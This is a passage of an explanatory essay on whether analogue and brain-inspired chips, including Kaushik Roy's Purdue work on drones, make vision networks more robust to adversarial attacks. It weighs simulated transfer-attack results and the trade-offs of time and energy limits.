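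Errors that only hide the gradient may still help in practice, because someone who wants to fool a car with a printed sign may not have the car's chip. Roy and colleagues point out that manufacturers may not publish enough detail to model it, and differences between individual chips could make the attack harder. But a rough model may be enough. When the attacker used the 26% crossbar to attack the 14% one at 1/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 31.8%, compared with 46.1% when the attacker ignored the errors. An attacker could also buy a car with the same chip.

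The protection may not last either. Analogue devices change over time (Li, 2026), so a chip that resists an attack when new would need retesting later. If designers remove the errors, they will also remove the accidental defence. The most accurate of the three simulated crossbars was already slightly less robust than exact hardware under projected gradient descent at 1/255 (17.6% against 19.6%).

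### Purdue's programme for drones

Kaushik Roy's broader case for brain-inspired hardware is mainly about efficiency. In Purdue University's *Brain-inspired AI hardware helps autonomous devices operate efficiently and independently*, he argues that today's machines waste energy moving data between separate memory and processing units, a separation the brain doesn't seem to have. A drone has little power and has to react quickly to obstacles, so his group wants to design the drone's sensors, networks and chips together.

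The group processes signals from event cameras with hybrid networks that combine spiking and conventional layers. The spiking layers help to follow motion, and the conventional layers are easier to train. One of these hybrids, Spike-FlowNet, estimates how things move across the view. The group is also working on ways for a vision system to concentrate on one region at a time, as people do when they move their eyes.

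The last part of the plan is a chip that computes inside its memory. One device under development is an artificial synapse with a magnetic layer. An electric current changes the layer's magnetic structure, which affects how strongly later currents pass. Such a device could store a weight and change it as the system learns.

The group has flown a drone around moving rings in real time, using only vision sensors. The drone had to estimate how objects were moving and how far away they were, then plan a path. The flight shows that the sensing and the algorithms can work together on a real vehicle, but it isn't evidence for the complete design because the in-memory hardware is still in development.

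Purdue's announcement gives no figures for energy or delay and reports no test of robustness. The flight does not show how the drone would perform in fog or glare, or with a ring painted with an adversarial pattern. A fair test would compare it in such conditions with a drone that has an ordinary camera and a conventional network.

### Whether a chip can make vision more robust

There is a strong argument that changing the hardware alone can't make a network more robust. Robust accuracy depends only on which answer the network gives to each possible picture. If two chips compute exactly the same function, every perturbation that fools one will fool the other, even if one is faster or uses less energy. An analogue chip computes a slightly different function because of its errors, but nobody chose those errors to correct the network's mistakes. There is therefore little reason to expect them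 to help, and the simulated attacks mostly support this.

Supporters of co-design can accept this and reply that hardware determines which functions a machine can afford to run. A car or drone has a limited time to answer and a limited amount of power. Write R<sub>ε</sub>(f) for the robust accuracy of a function f at budget ε, and F(h, B) for all the functions that hardware h can run within a time and energy limit B. The best that a designer can achieve is

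$$\max_{f\,\in\,F(h,\,B)} R_{\varepsilon}(f)$$

A more efficient chip does not directly affect R<sub>ε</sub>(f), but it makes the set F(h, B) larger. If a network takes 10 milliseconds per pass and must produce an output within 33 milliseconds, it can make three passes. A chip four times as fast would allow 13. The extra passes could help a network such as RAFT, which Garcia-Duran and colleagues found to be more robust with more rounds of refinement.

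More computation doesn't always make a network more robust, though. Sharmin and colleagues' spiking network resisted a transferred attack better when it ran for fewer time steps. A designer would need to know which extra computation improves robustness before building a chip to run that computation more efficiently.

Faster sampling helps with errors that vary randomly between frames, but not with those that persist. Suppose random noise makes a detector miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently each time. A majority vote over five frames would miss the pedestrian less than 1% of the time. But fog or an adversarial pattern printed on a coat lasts across frames, so the errors it causes would tend to repeat. Faster sampling also may not need special hardware, since a fast ordinary camera almost matched the event camera system in Gehrig and Scaramuzza's driving tests.

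The reply is therefore reasonable, but it needs evidence from systems with the same limits on time and energy. Researchers would have to choose the most robust network that each chip can run within those limits, then attack both networks with full knowledge of the hardware. If the co-designed system were more robust, an ordinary chip computing the same function should be equally robust but exceed the time or energy limit.

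More efficient training could also help make networks more robust, since adversarial training takes so much computation. The crossbars that Roy and colleagues simulated would not help directly, because they are designed to run already-trained networks and can't send back the gradients needed for training.
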